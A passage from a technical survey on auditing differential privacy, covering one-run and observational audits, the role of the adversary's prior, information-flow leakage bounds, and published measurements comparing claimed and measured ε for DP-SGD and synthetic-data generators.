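where the probabilities average over all the other coins as well as the mechanism's noise. This is the likelihood ratio used in noiseless privacy. The best attacker guesses about the canaries for which ℓᵢ is furthest from zero, and each guess is right with probability e^|ℓᵢ|/(1 + e^|ℓᵢ|). The audit can approach the true ε only if, for every value below ε, the number of canaries whose |ℓᵢ| reaches that value grows without limit as the auditor adds more canaries. Mechanisms that treat every record separately, such as randomised response, meet this condition. A single count does not.

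DP-SGD lies between these extremes, because each step adds up the gradients of many records. Auditors reduce the interference by giving each canary a gradient that changes only one model parameter, different for each canary. In simulations at ε = 2, Keinan and colleagues found that using four canaries per parameter gave an average bound of 0.60, compared with 0.45 for one. Up to a point, the extra guesses raised the bound more than the added interference lowered it.

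*Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* (Xiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) addressed a different loss, which occurs when the auditor converts the number of correct guesses into a bound. Steinke and colleagues' formula treats every guess as if it could be as accurate as ε permits. Under Gaussian noise, most outputs reveal far less than that, so the same number of correct guesses is stronger evidence of leakage than the formula implies. Xiang and colleagues start from the mechanism's full trade-off curve. They calculate how many errors to expect among the r most confident of n guesses if the mechanism leaked as much as that curve allows, and reject the curve if the attacker made significantly fewer.

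In tests by Xiang and colleagues, the bound came close to the true ε when the mechanism added Gaussian or Laplace noise to each bit separately. It also worked at δ = 0.01, where the older formula gave no useful bound with more than 100 bits. But these mechanisms treat each record separately, so the records don't interfere with each other. For DP-SGD, the method gave higher bounds than its predecessors, but they do not claim to have closed the gap. A better conversion can't recover information that the attacker loses to interference from the other canaries.

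### Audits that plant nothing

Even a single-run audit with canaries requires control over the training data. Kalemaj, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Observational Auditing of Label Privacy*, leave the training data unchanged and introduce the randomness after training. Their method tests whether a model reveals the labels it learned from, such as whether a user clicked on an advertisement. For each training record, the auditor shows the attacker either the real label or a substitute, with equal probability, and the attacker uses the model to guess which it is. The substitutes come from another model, which can be an earlier version of the model being audited.

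The method depends on how realistic the substitutes are. Suppose the records are images, and one in ten substitute labels is obviously wrong, while none of the real labels are. An attacker shown 1,000 images would see about 50 obviously wrong labels. If he guessed "substitute" for those and made no other guesses, he would be right every time without using the model. The one-run formula would then give an ε of at least 2.8, even for a model trained without any labels. Kalemaj and colleagues add a parameter to the formula to allow for the difference between real and substitute labels. They also assume that an attacker with realistic computing power can't tell the two apart without the audited model. If that assumption is wrong, the audit can overestimate the leak. As in any audit, a weak attacker leads to an underestimate.

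An outsider may have only the finished model. For this case, *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (Cebere, Even and colleagues, 2026) compares records known to be in the training data with others known not to be. If the developer set aside a random test set, its records can serve as the non-members, and the one-run method applies with little change. Otherwise the two groups may differ for reasons unrelated to the model. In the paper's example, the known members are books from before 2020 and the non-members are books from after 2023. Anyone can tell these apart by vocabulary and topic, so an uncorrected audit would find a serious leak even in a program that ignores its data and always gives the same output. Humphries and colleagues' attacker exploited the same kind of difference by recognising a patient's hospital rather than her record.

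Their correction uses the *propensity score* π, the probability that a record is a member given only its contents. It replaces the fair coin with one whose bias depends on the record. By Bayes' rule, the odds of membership after seeing the model are

π/(1 − π) × likelihood ratio,

and differential privacy limits only the likelihood ratio. The simpler of two corrections subtracts the largest effect that the contents alone could have. If every score lies between 0.2 and 0.8, that effect is ln 4, or about 1.39. An audit that found a total ε of 2 would then attribute only 0.61 to the model.

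This correction is stricter than necessary if most scores are close to one half, so Cebere and colleagues also adjust for each guess separately, discarding some guesses at random. In the version for trade-off curves, a correct guess about a record with a score of 0.5 always counts. At a score of 0.8 it counts with probability 1/4, and at 0.99 with probability of about 1%. In a simulation with a true μ of 2/3, the uncorrected bound rose above the true value as the groups grew more different, while the corrected bounds remained valid.

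In practice, the auditor has to estimate the scores. If she underestimates how much the groups differ, she will attribute some of that difference to the model. A critic can refute her estimates by finding a better way to tell the groups apart, but nobody can prove the estimates correct.

When the contents fully reveal membership, every score is 0 or 1, and Cebere and colleagues proved that an audit is then impossible. The correction discards every guess because the attacker could have made it without the model. With the old and new books, a model that memorised its training data could show the same differences between the two groups as a model that only picked up the style of older books. To tell the two models apart, the auditor would need some old books that the developer left out or some new ones that the developer used.

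## Whether fixing the prior weakens an audit

Differential privacy covers adversaries with any prior beliefs, whereas an auditor has to choose her datasets and her coin before she starts. A critic might therefore argue as follows:

1. Differential privacy protects people against adversaries with every possible prior.
2. An audit fixes a single prior over datasets, usually a fair coin between one with the canary and one without.
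3. An adversary with a different prior could exploit a leak that the auditor's prior hides.
4. The audit therefore tests protection against only some adversaries.

The first two statements are correct, so the conclusion depends on the third. That statement is false if the other adversary considers the same two datasets as the auditor and disagrees only about how likely each one is. It can be true if he considers datasets that she never tests. An auditor can also miss a leak if she lets the other records vary at random or reports only an average score.

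### A fair coin between two datasets

Suppose an output is 20 times as likely with Alice's record in the dataset as without it. An adversary who was 50% sure that her record was there becomes 95% sure. One who started at 1% ends up at 17%, and one who started at 90% ends up at 99.4%. All three multiply their odds by 20, and this ratio depends only on the mechanism and the two datasets. If an auditor establishes the ratio using a fair coin to decide whether to include the record, it also holds for any other prior. She has then refuted any claim that the mechanism satisfies pure differential privacy with ε below ln 20, or about 3.

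Most adversaries are unsure about many records at once, and it is less obvious that a coin between two datasets tests protection against them. The second half of Theorem 2.2 by Kasiviswanathan and Smith supplies the link. The first half shows that differential privacy limits how far an adversary's conclusions with a person's record can differ from his conclusions without it, whatever his prior. The second half goes the other way. If that difference is at most ε/2 for every prior, every output and every person, the mechanism is 3ε-differentially private, provided ε is at most 0.45. The proof needs only fair coins:

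1. Take two neighbouring datasets that differ in person i's record, and an adversary who considers them equally likely.
2. If the mechanism replaces that record with a default value before running, the two datasets become identical. The output then cannot favour either, and the adversary's beliefs stay at one half.
3. With the real record, his beliefs may therefore lie anywhere between 1/2 − ε/2 and 1/2 + ε/2.
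4. His prior odds were 1, so his posterior odds equal the likelihood ratio. The ratio is at most (1 + ε)/(1 − ε), which is below e^(3ε) for the permitted values of ε.

The theorem is correct, although line 3 of the printed proof uses ε instead of ε/2, which would make the last inequality false. An auditor also does not need the loose factor of 3. If an adversary who starts with a 50% prior can become 95% sure, the true ε is at least ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9.

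Together, the two halves answer the critic for pure differential privacy. Suppose an adversary, whatever his beliefs, would reach conclusions with and without Alice's record that differ by more than ε allows. The proof of the first half shows that he must consider some dataset possible in which replacing Alice's record changes the output's probability by more than a factor of e^ε. An auditor who flips a fair coin to choose between that dataset and its altered neighbour will find the violation, given enough runs.

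Kasiviswanathan and Smith extend the argument to δ above zero. The coin selects each dataset in half the runs, so a set of outputs with probability δ over all the runs has probability at most 2δ under either dataset. Averaging over the coin can therefore understate the probability of a rare failure by at most a factor of two.

The choice of prior does matter if the auditor reports changes in probability, but not if she converts them into changes in odds.

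### One prior that covers every dataset

An auditor who does not know which two datasets to compare could draw whole datasets at random from one prior. Tschantz and colleagues explain what such a prior would need, using the version of differential privacy that conditions on all the records at once. Once the complete dataset is given, only the mechanism's randomness remains, so the prior has no effect on the output probabilities. It determines only which datasets can come up.

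Tschantz and colleagues state this version for every prior, but they note that one prior is enough if it gives every possible dataset a positive probability, as the uniform prior does. A prior that rules out some records can hide a leak. Their example is a mechanism that leaks only when both entries are 2, in a population where nobody has a 2.

This result concerns exact probabilities, which an auditor has to estimate from repeated runs. There are about 10^301 possible datasets of 1,000 yes-or-no answers, so under a uniform prior she would practically never draw the same one twice. She therefore could not compare the outputs of any particular pair of neighbouring datasets. She could group her runs by one person's answer, but that would average over everyone else's answers.

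### A ceiling on average leakage

Researchers in *quantitative information flow*, a branch of computer security that measures how much a program's output reveals about a secret, have a similar result about priors. They write a mechanism as a table with a row for each possible secret and a column for each output. Each cell holds the probability of that output given that secret. The adversary has a prior over the secrets, and a gain function represents his goal by scoring each action he might take against each possible secret. The leakage is his expected gain after seeing the output divided by his expected gain without seeing it.

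In *Beyond Epsilon*, Gonze, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) apply this framework to local differential privacy, in which each person randomises her own answer before sending it. They use a known limit on leakage, the *average-case capacity*, which is the sum of each column's largest entry. This limit holds for every prior and every goal whose gains are never negative.

Replacing each entry in a column with the column's largest entry cannot lower the adversary's expected gain. The entries in each column then no longer depend on the secret, so his best action is the one he would have chosen without the output. His expected gain becomes what it would have been without the output, multiplied by the sum of the column maxima.

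An adversary with a uniform prior who gets one guess at the secret reaches this limit. In the coin-flip survey, the largest entry in each of the two columns is 3/4, so the capacity is 3/4 + 3/4 = 1.5. This adversary has a 50% chance of guessing correctly before seeing the answer and a 75% chance after, which is 1.5 times as high. An adversary who was already 90% sure of "yes" would guess "yes" after either answer, so his chance of being right doesn't improve and his leakage is 1. *Differential Privacy: on the trade-off between Utility and Information Leakage* (2011) explains the difference this way: an attacker who knows less to begin with has more to learn.

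Choosing between an auditor's two datasets with a fair coin gives the uniform prior. The capacity for two datasets is 1 plus the largest gap that any attack can achieve between its detection rate and its false positive rate. Estimating that gap with a fair coin therefore gives an upper bound on the average leakage between these datasets for every other prior. The full trade-off function provides more information than the gap alone. Gonze and colleagues use the fact that, when there are only two possible secrets, one mechanism leaks no more than another to any adversary exactly when its trade-off function is nowhere lower.

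Average leakage still differs from ε, which concerns the most revealing output. The leakage measure that corresponds to ε is the *max-case capacity*, the largest factor by which any single output can raise an adversary's gain, over all priors and goals. In the local model, it equals e^ε for the smallest ε the protocol satisfies, because any two answers that one person might give count as neighbours.

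In a central database, two datasets can differ in many records, so the ceiling for the whole database is much higher than the ceiling for one person. Alvim, Andrés and colleagues (2011), in *On the relation between Differential Privacy and Quantitative Information Flow*, calculated both for average leakage. If a person's record has v possible values and the adversary knows all the others, an ε-differentially private mechanism can multiply his chance of guessing it by at most

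v e^ε / (v − 1 + e^ε).

At ε = 1, this limit is 1.46 for two values and 2.32 for ten. For all the records of u people, the limit is the same expression raised to the power u. With 100 yes-or-no records, that is a factor of about 3 × 10^16, although the chance of guessing the whole database would still be only about 1 in 40 trillion.

In the max case, no single prior plays the role of the uniform one. Saeidian and colleagues found that the largest ratio of posterior to prior only approaches e^ε as the adversary's uncertainty shrinks, and that no prior giving every dataset a nonzero probability reaches it. In the coin-flip survey, an answer of "yes" multiplies a prior of 50% by 1.5 and a prior of 1% by 2.94. An auditor who reports this ratio therefore gets a result that depends on her prior, whereas the likelihood ratio is 3 whatever the prior.

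Two protocols with the same ε can have very different average-case capacities. Gonze and colleagues compared seven protocols, including the following two. Suppose each person has one of 50 possible answers and ε = 4.

- *Generalised randomised response* reports the true answer with a probability of 53%, and otherwise a random wrong one.
- *Binary local hashing* divides the 50 answers into two groups at random, then reports which group contains the true answer. It names the right group with a probability of 98%.

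By their formulas, the capacities are 26.4 and 1.96. An adversary who considers all 50 answers equally likely guesses correctly 53% of the time under the first protocol and 4% under the second, binary hashing. But an adversary who has already narrowed the answer down to two becomes 98% sure of one of them in 54% of cases under the first protocol and in 50% under binary hashing. The uniform prior gives a valid ceiling on each protocol's average leakage, but someone who relied on it alone would wrongly think that binary hashing also protects people from the better-informed adversary.

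### Uncertainty about the other records

In a one-run audit, the attacker trying to detect one canary does not know which other canaries are in the dataset, so each output distribution he has to recognise is a mixture over all possible combinations of those canaries.

Let w(r) be the probability of arrangement r. Write Pᵣ for the output distribution with the target canary and arrangement r, and Qᵣ for the distribution without the canary. The mixtures are P = Σ w(r)Pᵣ and Q = Σ w(r)Qᵣ. If Pᵣ(S) ≤ e^ε × Qᵣ(S) + δ for every arrangement, then

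P(S) = Σ w(r) Pᵣ(S) ≤ Σ w(r) [e^ε Qᵣ(S) + δ] = e^ε Q(S) + δ,

and the same holds with P and Q swapped. Mixing therefore never makes the canary easier to detect than it is under the most revealing arrangement. Tschantz and colleagues use this step, with δ = 0, to prove that differential privacy limits the effect of changing one record in any population.

The converse fails, because a mixture can look private even if none of its components is, as with the exact count of 1,001 yes-or-no answers. An audit of a noisy count can lose much of its power to detect a canary in this way. With Laplace noise at ε = 1 and all other records known, the best attack guesses correctly 70% of the time whether the canary was included. With the same mechanism, its accuracy falls to 54% if 100 other canaries are each present with probability one half, and to 50.4% if there are 10,000 others.

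The proof requires the weights w(r) to be the same with and without the target canary. Independent coins ensure this, so knowing the other records can't hurt an attacker in such an audit, since he can always ignore them. Outside an audit, records may be correlated, so the weights may change with the target's record. The mixtures can then be easier to tell apart than any of the separate pairs, as with the ten relatives who were either all infected or all healthy. Tschantz and colleagues therefore call it misleading to describe the adversary who knows all the other records as the strong one.

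Fixing the other records also has a drawback, because the audit then measures the full leak under one arrangement and nothing about the rest. Suppose a mechanism leaks the canary completely under 1% of arrangements and not at all under the others. An auditor who fixes one arrangement at random has a 99% chance of missing the leak. If she mixes over all of them, the leak is always present in her results, but the gap between the detection rate and the false positive rate is at most one percentage point. She would need many thousands of runs to distinguish that from chance.

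### Averages and rare outputs

An auditor who chooses the right pair of datasets can still miss a severe privacy loss by reporting only average success. For example, a hospital might publish the record of one patient chosen at random from 1,000. The average-case capacity for any one patient's record is at most 1.001, but every release exposes one patient's entire record.

*Differential Privacy versus Quantitative Information Flow* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2010) gives two examples in which average leakage approaches zero while ε grows without limit. In the first, the mechanism treats one secret differently from all the others. For instance, a mechanism might have ten outputs that are equally likely for every secret except one, for which the first output has a probability of 1 in 10,000. The likelihood ratio then reaches 1,000, so ε is about 6.9. But if that secret has a prior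 probability of one in a billion, the average leakage is less than a billionth of a bit.

Choosing a prior that makes the special secret reasonably likely solves that problem, because the leak then becomes visible. Changing the prior does not help with the other example. In its most extreme form, a secret has 1,000 possible values and the mechanism publishes a random value other than the true one. The average-case capacity is 1,000/999, so no adversary can increase his expected gain by more than about 0.1%, whatever his prior or goal. But no finite ε holds, because each output is impossible for one value of the secret. An adversary who has narrowed the secret down to two values has a 1 in 999 chance of learning it with certainty from each release.

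An auditor can find this leak by counting detections and false alarms separately. If the attack names one of the two values only when the mechanism publishes the other, it never raises a false alarm, but it detects the secret only about once in 1,000 runs. With the usual confidence limits, she needs nine detections and no false alarms to show that ε is above zero. That takes about 9,000 runs with each value, even with an ideal prior and pair of secrets.

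### One number in a billion

The hardest leak to find is one that occurs only with a particular record. Suppose each record is a nine-digit number, so there are a billion possibilities. A mechanism publishes how many records the dataset contains, with Laplace noise at ε = 0.1, but a programmer has left in an exception that makes it publish the exact count if one particular number is in the dataset.

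This mechanism violates differential privacy for every ε and every δ below 1. Adding the special number to any dataset that lacks it changes the published count from a number with random decimals to a whole number, so an attacker can tell the two datasets apart every time. If the auditor used the special number as her canary, six runs with it and six without would be enough to refute the claim of ε = 0.1.

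Suppose she picks her canaries at random instead. The chance that at least one of 1,000 is the special number is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^1,000 ≈ 0.000001,

or one in a million. For an even chance of finding it, she would need about 693 million random canaries. With six runs on each side for every canary, that is more than 8 billion runs. All the other canaries behave exactly as a proof of ε = 0.1 predicts, with the best attack right 52.4% of the time. Even if she could average this figure over all billion possible canaries, the special number would raise it by less than a billionth.

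Her prior in this audit gives every number the same positive probability, so it includes the special number, but she would have to draw from it hundreds of millions of times before that number was likely to come up. The fair coin does not cause this problem. Testing some numbers does not help her choose the next one, because she cannot tell from the outputs whether she is getting closer. A leak that grows with the size of a record would be easier to find, since she could keep trying more extreme records.

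In this case, the critic is right that the audit tests only some adversaries. An adversary who thinks that 1,000 participants have random numbers expects a release without noise about once in a million times, but one who knows that the owner of the special number took part expects it every time. If he also knows who else is in the dataset, he can tell from the exact count whether Alice is.

Kasiviswanathan and Smith also define a weaker guarantee, *local semantic privacy*, which has to hold only for one chosen prior. They prove it for mechanisms that may fail on some datasets, as long as such failures are unlikely under the prior. This lets a data holder match the noise to how much one record could change the result for likely datasets, instead of for the worst possible dataset. The theorem requires most datasets under the prior to have only safe neighbours, so it does not cover the mechanism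 with the exception. Every dataset without the special number has an unsafe neighbour there, because one of its records can be swapped for that number.

An auditor who can read the source code would see the exception, use the special number as her canary, and find the violation with a fair coin in about a dozen runs.

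## What audits of private training have found as the assumed adversary grows stronger

Private models have needed a large ε to be accurate, so developers have a reason to hope that the ε proved for DP-SGD overstates the leakage. Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, cite results up to 2022 on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The best private model classified only 60% of the test images correctly with ε near 1. Exceeding 80% required an ε of about 8, which allows a likelihood ratio of about 3,000. Models trained without privacy exceed 99%. If the true leakage at ε = 8 were much smaller than the proof allows, a developer could have both the more accurate model and good protection.

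Auditors have been testing this hope since 2020. The ε they measure is usually far below the claimed ε when the adversary sees only the finished model. This gap can mean that the attack is weak, the proof is too pessimistic, or a weaker adversary actually learns less.

### Planted records and random starting weights

In *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2020), Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea replaced one, two, four or eight training records with copies of one poisoned record, then tried to detect the change in the finished model. Replacing k records can change the probability of an output by a factor of up to e^(kε), so they divided the logarithm of the measured probability ratio by k.

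Earlier poisoning attacks relied on records with very large gradients, which DP-SGD clips. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, one such attack gave a lower bound of at most 0.11 even when training added no noise. Jagielski and colleagues instead built a record that points in the direction in which the training data vary least, and gave it the label the model considered least likely. The record's gradient is still distinguishable in that direction after clipping.

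They tested this attack on Purchase-100, a set of shopping records, with a claimed ε of 4. Using 500 models trained with the poisoned records and 500 trained without them, they measured an ε of at least 0.46 at 99% confidence. Ordinary membership inference gave 0.04. A perfect attack would have given 4.54 with the same number of models, so the number of runs alone does not explain the low result.

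Next they varied the starting weights. Developers usually draw these at random, but the proof for DP-SGD holds for any starting weights, including ones the adversary knows. The table shows the measured ε for a small network on Fashion-MNIST, with a clipping length of 1.

| Claimed ε | Same starting weights every time | Usual random weights | Random weights with twice the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
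| 4 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 16 | 2.16 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| None (no noise added) | 4.54 | 0.42 | 0.09 |

The bottom row shows that a low measured ε does not guarantee protection. Without noise, the proof gives no finite ε, and the attack succeeded every time when the starting weights were fixed. With the usual random starting weights, the ε measured with the same attack was only 0.42. The random weights hid the poisoned record from an adversary who did not know them, but an adversary who obtained them could use the attack in the first column. All these models had a training accuracy of 96% to 98%, so accuracy did not reveal the difference.

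### From an ordinary record to a worst-case dataset

Nasr, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Adversary Instantiation*, compared six adversaries, most of them stronger than the one before:

1. An adversary with ordinary access queries the finished model about a record drawn at random from the usual data.
2. A poisoning adversary plants a record that he has altered to make similar models misclassify it.
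3. An observer plants the same kind of record and also sees the model after every training step.
4. An adaptive adversary designs a new record before each step.
5. A gradient adversary skips records and inserts a gradient of his own choice.
6. A dataset adversary also chooses all the other training data.

Each experiment had about 1,000 trials, which limited the measured ε to at most 5.6. With a claimed ε of 4 on CIFAR-10, the adversary with ordinary access detected the record 1.7% of the time and raised false alarms 0.2% of the time. After allowing for chance, Nasr and colleagues could certify an ε of only 0.31. Without that allowance, the observed rates would give ln(0.017/0.002), or about 2.1. Ten times as many trials with the same rates would have raised the certified ε to about 1.55, so the small number of trials was a good part of the reason it was so low.

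Seeing every intermediate model helped the adversary surprisingly little. On shopping records with a claimed ε of 2, the audit measured an ε of 0.25 for the observer and 0.37 for the adaptive adversary. The gradient adversary reached 0.3 against a claim of 1, and the gap widened at larger claimed values. The dataset adversary reached 3.6 against a claim of 4.

To get that close, Nasr and colleagues built a dataset that the untrained model already labelled perfectly, so the other records had gradients of zero and could not obscure the planted gradient. They also set the learning rate to zero, so that DP-SGD's noise could not change the model and make those gradients nonzero. Nobody would train a useful model this way, but the guarantee still applies because differential privacy covers every dataset and the proof allows any learning rate.

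A simple sum over the training steps gives an ε above 10,000 for an accurate neural network, and years of work on the same algorithm had brought the proven value below 10. With a measured value of 3.6, better proofs could bring the bound only slightly below 4. Nasr and colleagues concluded that any further large reduction would have to assume a weaker adversary or change the algorithm.

The 2021 methods did not settle whether ordinary training data offer extra protection. Against a gradient adversary on CIFAR-10, they measured an ε of less than 1 when the claimed ε was 8. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) showed that most of this gap came from the audit, rather than from the gradients of 50,000 real photographs hiding the planted gradient.

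The planted gradient, or canary, is zero for every model parameter except one, where it equals the clipping length. At each step, the auditor computes one noisy sum of gradients with the canary and one without it, then measures how far each sum points in the canary's direction. Other records usually contribute little in that direction, so she sees mainly DP-SGD's Gaussian noise, with or without a known shift. Because every step supplies new observations, two training runs can replace thousands. She estimates the leakage of one step, then uses the mathematics of the privacy proof to add it up over the whole run.

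They then used several methods to convert the same attack's error rates into a bound. The model was a large image network trained on CIFAR-10 with a claimed ε of 8.

| Formula for the bound | With confidence limits | With Bayesian limits |
|---|---|---|
| General (ε, δ) formula | 3.63 | 5.07 |
| DP-SGD's own trade-off curve | 5.80 | 7.09 |

The adversary is equally strong in all four cells. The new attack accounts for most of the rise from below 1 to 3.63, and better statistics account for the rise from 3.63 to 7.09. The best method also gave about 7 for shopping records and for images made of random pixels, so realistic data provided hardly any extra protection against an adversary this strong.

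Such precision helps find bugs. In one test, Nasr and colleagues added too little noise to a training step with a claimed ε of 1.27. They detected the error with the Gaussian trade-off curve once the true ε reached 1.57, but with the general formula they missed it even at 2.17.

The strong adversary is also realistic in some settings. In *federated learning*, many devices train a model together, and each sends gradients computed from its own data. A participant can submit any gradient and see the model change during training.

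### When the adversary sees only the finished model

Most developers compute the gradients themselves and release only the final model. The 2023 audit by Nasr and colleagues covered this case too, with 1,000 models trained on CIFAR-10 plus a canary image and 1,000 trained without the canary. The canary was either blank or mislabelled. They measured an ε of about 1.6, against a claimed ε of 8. They got lower values for a smaller network and for shopping records, and nothing above zero for random pixels.

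Nasr and colleagues warn that the fall from 7.1 to 1.6 reflects random sampling as well as the adversary's poorer view. In most of their step-by-step audits, every step included the canary, whereas in the final-model audits a step included it only when DP-SGD happened to pick it. An attack on a sampled mechanism needs very low false positive rates to come near the proven limit.

An adversary who plants images but sees every step falls between these two cases. With the large network, he came close to the claimed ε for values below 10. The observer of 2021 had gained little from seeing every step, probably because he made poor use of what he saw.

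Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024), in *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, showed that an adversary who chooses the starting weights can learn much more from the finished model. They first trained a model without privacy on data similar to the private data, then used its weights as the starting point for private training. Ordinary records have small gradients at those weights because the model already handles them well. A blank canary image still has a large gradient, so its effect is easier to detect. For comparison, they also ran the audit with random starting weights, which were the same for every model.

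| Claimed ε | MNIST, random weights | MNIST, chosen weights | CIFAR-10, random weights | CIFAR-10, chosen weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.54 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 1.89 | 0.20 | 1.43 |
| 10 | 3.41 | 6.48 | 0.69 | 4.96 |

Each figure is an average over five audits, each using 100 models with the canary and 100 without. More preliminary training made the canary easier to detect. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, five passes over the preliminary data reduced the average clipped gradient of the ordinary records from 1.00 to 0.51, while the measured ε rose from 3.41 to 6.48. With only 1,000 private training images, the measured values at ε = 10 rose to 7.21 for MNIST and 6.95 for CIFAR-10.

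The near-zero results at a claimed ε of 1 provide little evidence about either the attack or the proof. At δ = 10⁻⁵, even the best possible attack on Gaussian noise at that level guesses wrong about 45% of the time. With 100 models on each side, an auditor cannot distinguish this from random guessing.

An adversary could choose the starting weights in practice, because many developers download a public model and fine-tune it on private data, and whoever published that model chose its weights. Annamalai and De Cristofaro also audited a network that others had trained on public images, fine-tuning only its last layer with DP-SGD. At a claimed ε of 10, the measured value is 8.30 in their paper's introduction and 9.33 in its results section. Either is close to the claim, even though the adversary saw only the finished model.

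Like the 2023 team, Annamalai and De Cristofaro chose the attack's threshold using the same scores from which they calculated the bound, so both teams' figures may be somewhat too high. In the last-layer tests, the highest bound from five audits exceeded the claimed ε when ε was 1, 2 and 4. Annamalai and De Cristofaro attribute this to random variation.

Their audits used all the data at every step, so they don't show how much random sampling protects people when the adversary sees only the final model. Cebere, Bellet and Papernot (2024) studied an adversary who inserts gradients into training but sees nothing until training ends. Modi and colleagues count this audit as nearly tight, but Annamalai and De Cristofaro say a significant gap remained when each step used a random sample.

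The table lists the main results for DP-SGD. The claimed ε, the data and the statistics differ between rows, so the fairest comparisons are between rows from the same audit.

| Audit | Training data | What the adversary sees and controls | Models or trials | Claimed ε | Measured ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jagielski and colleagues | Purchase-100 | Final model; up to eight poisoned records | 500 on each side | 4 | 0.46 |
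| Nasr and colleagues, 2021 | CIFAR-10 | Queries to the final model; one ordinary record | 1,000 | 4 | 0.31 |
| Nasr and colleagues, 2021 | Artificial | Every step; planted gradients and all other data | 1,000 | 4 | 3.6 |
| Nasr and colleagues, 2023 | CIFAR-10 | Final model; one planted image | 1,000 on each side | 8 | 1.6 |
| Nasr and colleagues, 2023 | CIFAR-10 | Every step; planted gradients | 2 | 8 | 7.1 |
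| Annamalai and De Cristofaro | Half of CIFAR-10 | Final model; one planted image, random starting weights | 100 on each side, five times | 10 | 0.69 |
| Annamalai and De Cristofaro | Half of CIFAR-10 | Final model; one planted image, chosen starting weights | 100 on each side, five times | 10 | 4.96 |

### A worst-case pair for synthetic data

Organisations also use differential privacy to generate *synthetic data*, artificial records that imitate the statistics of real ones. AIM, a leading method for tables, repeatedly picks a set of columns that its current model describes badly, measures their joint distribution with added Gaussian noise, and updates the model. Each choice depends on earlier results, so an auditor who fixes the sets of columns in advance does not test AIM as it actually runs.

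Ganev, Doroshenko and colleagues (2026), in *Tight End-to-End Accounting for Differentially Private Synthetic Data*, audited a version of AIM that kept this selection step. One dataset contained ten identical records of three zeros. The other added one record of three ones, which changes every statistic that AIM might measure by as much as a single record can. They ran the program 5,000 times on each dataset.

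Their attacks used the synthetic records, the program's internal measurements, or both. They trained a classifier on 4,000 of the runs, chose its threshold on another 2,000, and calculated the bound from the remaining 4,000. The proof gave a Gaussian parameter μ of 0.53, and they found that μ was at least 0.50 with 90% Bayesian probability. At δ = 10⁻⁵, these correspond to ε values of about 2.1 and 2.0.

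A dataset of ten identical records is no more realistic than the one the dataset adversary uses, but it shows that the bound proved for this program is nearly exact. A large gap between that bound and what an audit measures on an ordinary table would therefore have to come from the table or the attack.

### An attacker who already knows part of the record

In all these audits the adversary knows the canary completely and tries to find out whether the mechanism used it. Real attackers often know only part of a record and want the rest. An auditor who tests for this kind of attack has to separate what the output reveals from what the attacker could have guessed without it.

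Suppose people each give one of ten equally common answers, and randomise it themselves with ε = 1 before sending it. An attacker has learned from social media that Alice's answer is one of two. If her report is one of those two, he believes it. Otherwise, he guesses between them. Overall, he is right 57% of the time.

The bound by Balle and colleagues multiplies the success rate of the best blind guess by e^ε. If the auditor takes the blind success rate as 10%, because there are ten possible answers, the bound is 27% for ε = 1. The attacker succeeds 57% of the time, but most of his success came from social media, so the auditor would wrongly conclude that ε is at least ln(0.57/0.10), or about 1.7.

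Guerra-Balboa, Sauer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Disclosure Risk in Differential Privacy*, confirmed experimentally that attackers with such knowledge can exceed the older bounds. They propose a measure called *reconstruction advantage*, which extends an existing measure for guessing a single attribute. It is the attacker's success rate when the output is based on the target's record, minus his success rate when the output is based on a record drawn from the population. In the example, he would be right 50% of the time with a stranger's report, so his advantage is 7 percentage points.

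Guerra-Balboa and colleagues proved two kinds of limit on this advantage. The first holds whatever the attacker knows about the target. The second is exact for a given kind of prior knowledge, but an auditor can calculate it only if she knows fully how the mechanism works. They also derived the best possible attack for any mechanism, prior knowledge and attacker's goal.

They then audited programs for local differential privacy, the setting of this example. An earlier tool modeled only attackers who try to recover the whole record and know nothing specific about the target. The new audit gave higher lower bounds on ε for every mechanism they tested.

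### Weak attack, loose proof or real protection

A loose proof is the easiest explanation to rule out, because one successful attack is enough. Once an audit has measured an ε of 3.6, no correct proof for the same adversary and training procedure can give a much lower ε. The nearly tight audits therefore show that the standard proof for DP-SGD has little slack against an adversary who sees and controls everything.

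A new proof might still guarantee a smaller ε against a weaker adversary. For models whose error surface has a single valley, researchers have proved that hiding the intermediate models reduces the leakage. Annamalai and De Cristofaro cite a result that this does not hold for neural networks in general, where the standard analysis can be exact even if the adversary sees only the final model. Their own measurements imply that a proof covering any starting weights could not give an ε much below 6.48 for their MNIST training. To go much lower, a proof would have to use some fact about the weights, the data or the random sampling.

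Proofs are less exact for some ways of choosing the data for each training step, including the common method of shuffling the dataset and splitting it into batches. Annamalai and colleagues name the lack of tight proofs for shuffling and similar schemes as a main obstacle to tight audits. If an audit of a shuffled training run finds less leakage than the claimed bound allows, part of the gap may be due to a loose proof.

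Auditors can test whether an attack was weak by improving it while keeping the adversary's powers fixed. On Purchase-100, switching from membership inference to a poisoned record raised the bound from 0.04 to 0.46, but it also gave the adversary the power to plant data. Comparing the 2021 and 2023 gradient audits is a cleaner test because both adversaries could see every step and plant gradients.

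Nasr and colleagues also trained CIFAR-10 models with clipping but no noise and attacked only the finished models. They measured an ε between 23 and 41, depending on the clipping length, when a perfect attack would have given 44. The canary images therefore left a clear trace in these models, so the same kind of attack didn't measure only 1.6 with noise because the canaries were too ordinary to detect under any conditions.

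Modi and colleagues produced the most puzzling gap between proven and measured ε. Their version of DP-SGD scores each record during training and drops outliers, which hardly reduced accuracy. A record's score may depend on the other records only through the model, which DP-SGD has already made private. They proved that two datasets that differ in one record still differ in at most one after this filtering, so the proven ε stays the same. But a broad set of published audits, with planted images and access to only the finished model, measured an ε of about 0.

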